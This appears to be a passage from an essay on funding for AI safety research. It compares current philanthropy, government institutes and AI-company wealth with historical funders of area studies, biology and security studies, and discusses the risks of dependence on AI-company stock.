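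Security research was again the closest to AI safety. Jason Lyall could refuse to help the Air Force use his study of airstrikes to choose targets, but he could not stop others from using the idea. AI safety researchers face this problem more often, because the companies that need to adopt their methods could also use them to build more powerful systems. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

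### Who would take over the costs?

Federal agencies eventually replaced the Rockefeller Foundation as the main funders of American biology, and universities took over most of the cost of area studies. AI safety does not yet have a comparable funder to take over from philanthropy.

Several governments, including the US and UK, have set up AI safety institutes. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in an interview that these institutes have struggled to keep staff (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds outside research. It commissioned Epoch AI to study how researchers' predictions differ (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*). In July 2025 AISI opened a larger fund, the Alignment Project, with £15 million from several governments, companies and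 foundations.

Coefficient's grants are much larger. It renewed its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on rigorous methods for aligning AI. Irving had been AISI's chief scientist, so in this case a leading expert moved from government to a grantee. Berger hopes people will later move the other way, from grantees to regulators, as many did from Harvard's security center.

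It may be too early to expect public money on a large scale. Area studies was twelve years old when Congress passed Title VI, and Congress acted then because of Sputnik. Large-scale AI safety philanthropy is only slightly younger than that. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect, and governments would find experts already at work. But they might prefer to build their own institutes, as the American military built its own language school.

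Coefficient Giving seems to expect the next large sums to come from other philanthropists. It says it is expanding partly to prepare organizations for a possible wave of new donations, and that in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes. More donors would make the field less dependent on one couple, but they would not give researchers the security that tenured professors in area studies had when Ford left.

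AI companies are the other obvious successors. They could easily afford to fund outside safety research and have good reasons to want some of it, but its independence would be hard to protect. Berger told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." For now, AI safety is more like nuclear security, where no government or university replaced MacArthur as a funder, than like area studies or biology.

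### Fortunes made from AI

The Rockefeller fortune came from oil and the Ford and Sloan fortunes from cars, but most of the research they paid for had little to do with either. Many AI safety donors, by contrast, own part of the industry whose risks they want to reduce. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge 80% of Wealth to Philanthropy* (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders were each worth about $3.7 billion, which would make their pledge worth roughly $20 billion.

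Employees and investors could add much more. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that spending 10 percent of this a year would mean about $40 billion for all causes. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicts that tens of billions of dollars will go to effective altruism, the movement that much of AI safety philanthropy grew out of. Chen notes that Anthropic had sold shares to the public by late November.

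Coefficient has a stake as well. It holds investments in AI and biosecurity and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The promise reduces what Coefficient can gain from the investments, but it also gives a charity with no role in AI safety an interest in how well AI companies do.

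One danger is that the money will disappear. Chen asked several people familiar with AI safety funding how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose, say, 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One reported a 10 percent estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. If the $370 billion fell by 80 percent, spending 10 percent of the remainder would provide about $7.4 billion a year. The Rockefeller Foundation had to review its whole program when its returns fell in the Depression. More recently, effective altruism lost one of its best-known donors when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed.

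Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. This is partly right, since if donors' wealth rises as AI becomes more powerful, the most money will be available when the danger is greatest. But shares can also collapse because of a lawsuit, a recession or a government order while powerful models remain in use.

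Influence is a harder problem, because a nonprofit that depends on Anthropic shareholders might hesitate to recommend a rule that would cut Anthropic's value, even if no donor asked it to keep quiet. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny of leading AI companies as becoming "a derivative" of their valuations. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", and says that Coefficient has less at stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than the companies do. That doesn't settle how grantees would treat a proposal that threatened both companies.

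The worry extends beyond AI safety. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a debate between Berger and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy's place in a democracy. Asterisk's editors believe the technology industry has a mixed record, especially with sudden wealth.

Sloan's industry centers are a partial counterexample. Alfred Sloan made his fortune running General Motors, and his foundation later paid researchers to study the car industry and other industries. The electricity center at Carnegie Mellon shows that money from an industry does not always prevent unwelcome findings.

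Sloan had been dead for more than two decades when the first Sloan centers opened, and nobody expected their research to decide whether car companies should stop building more powerful cars. Many AI donors are alive, work at AI companies and hold large stakes in them. Some AI safety researchers want rules that could sharply reduce the value of those stakes, including Lifland and colleagues, who call for a pause in developing the most advanced systems. The Sloan centers are a reasonable precedent for using an industry's money to study it, but a much weaker one for using that money to propose restraining it.

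### Policy centers and technical research

On most of these points, the older programs are a better guide to policy centers than to technical research. A center such as CSET needs knowledgeable people, public information and good contacts in government, much as Harvard's security center did. It doesn't need a data center or access to an unreleased model. It can be useful quickly if its staff already have the right expertise, as William Perry and Ashton Carter did when the Soviet Union was collapsing.

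The comparison is also weak for policy work. Lorica thinks METR's findings make it more urgent for regulators to decide what counts as AI improving itself. To answer that question well, a policy center might need the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Cold War scholars also lacked secret information, but the American government had much of it and could show it to those it hired. With AI, the government may know less than the companies. Donors' investments are also a more direct problem in policy work, since a new law could suddenly change the value of their shares.

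Technical research varies more in how much it depends on AI companies. Researchers who want to know how the newest models behave before release depend almost entirely on the companies, and Weaver's program offers funders no precedent for that. Those who study public models are much freer. Mathematicians who work on the theory of alignment, such as those Jacob Tsimerman's institute hopes to attract, may need little beyond salaries, students and colleagues. They could work in a university much as Weaver's biologists did, though perhaps for only a few years before AI does much of their work.
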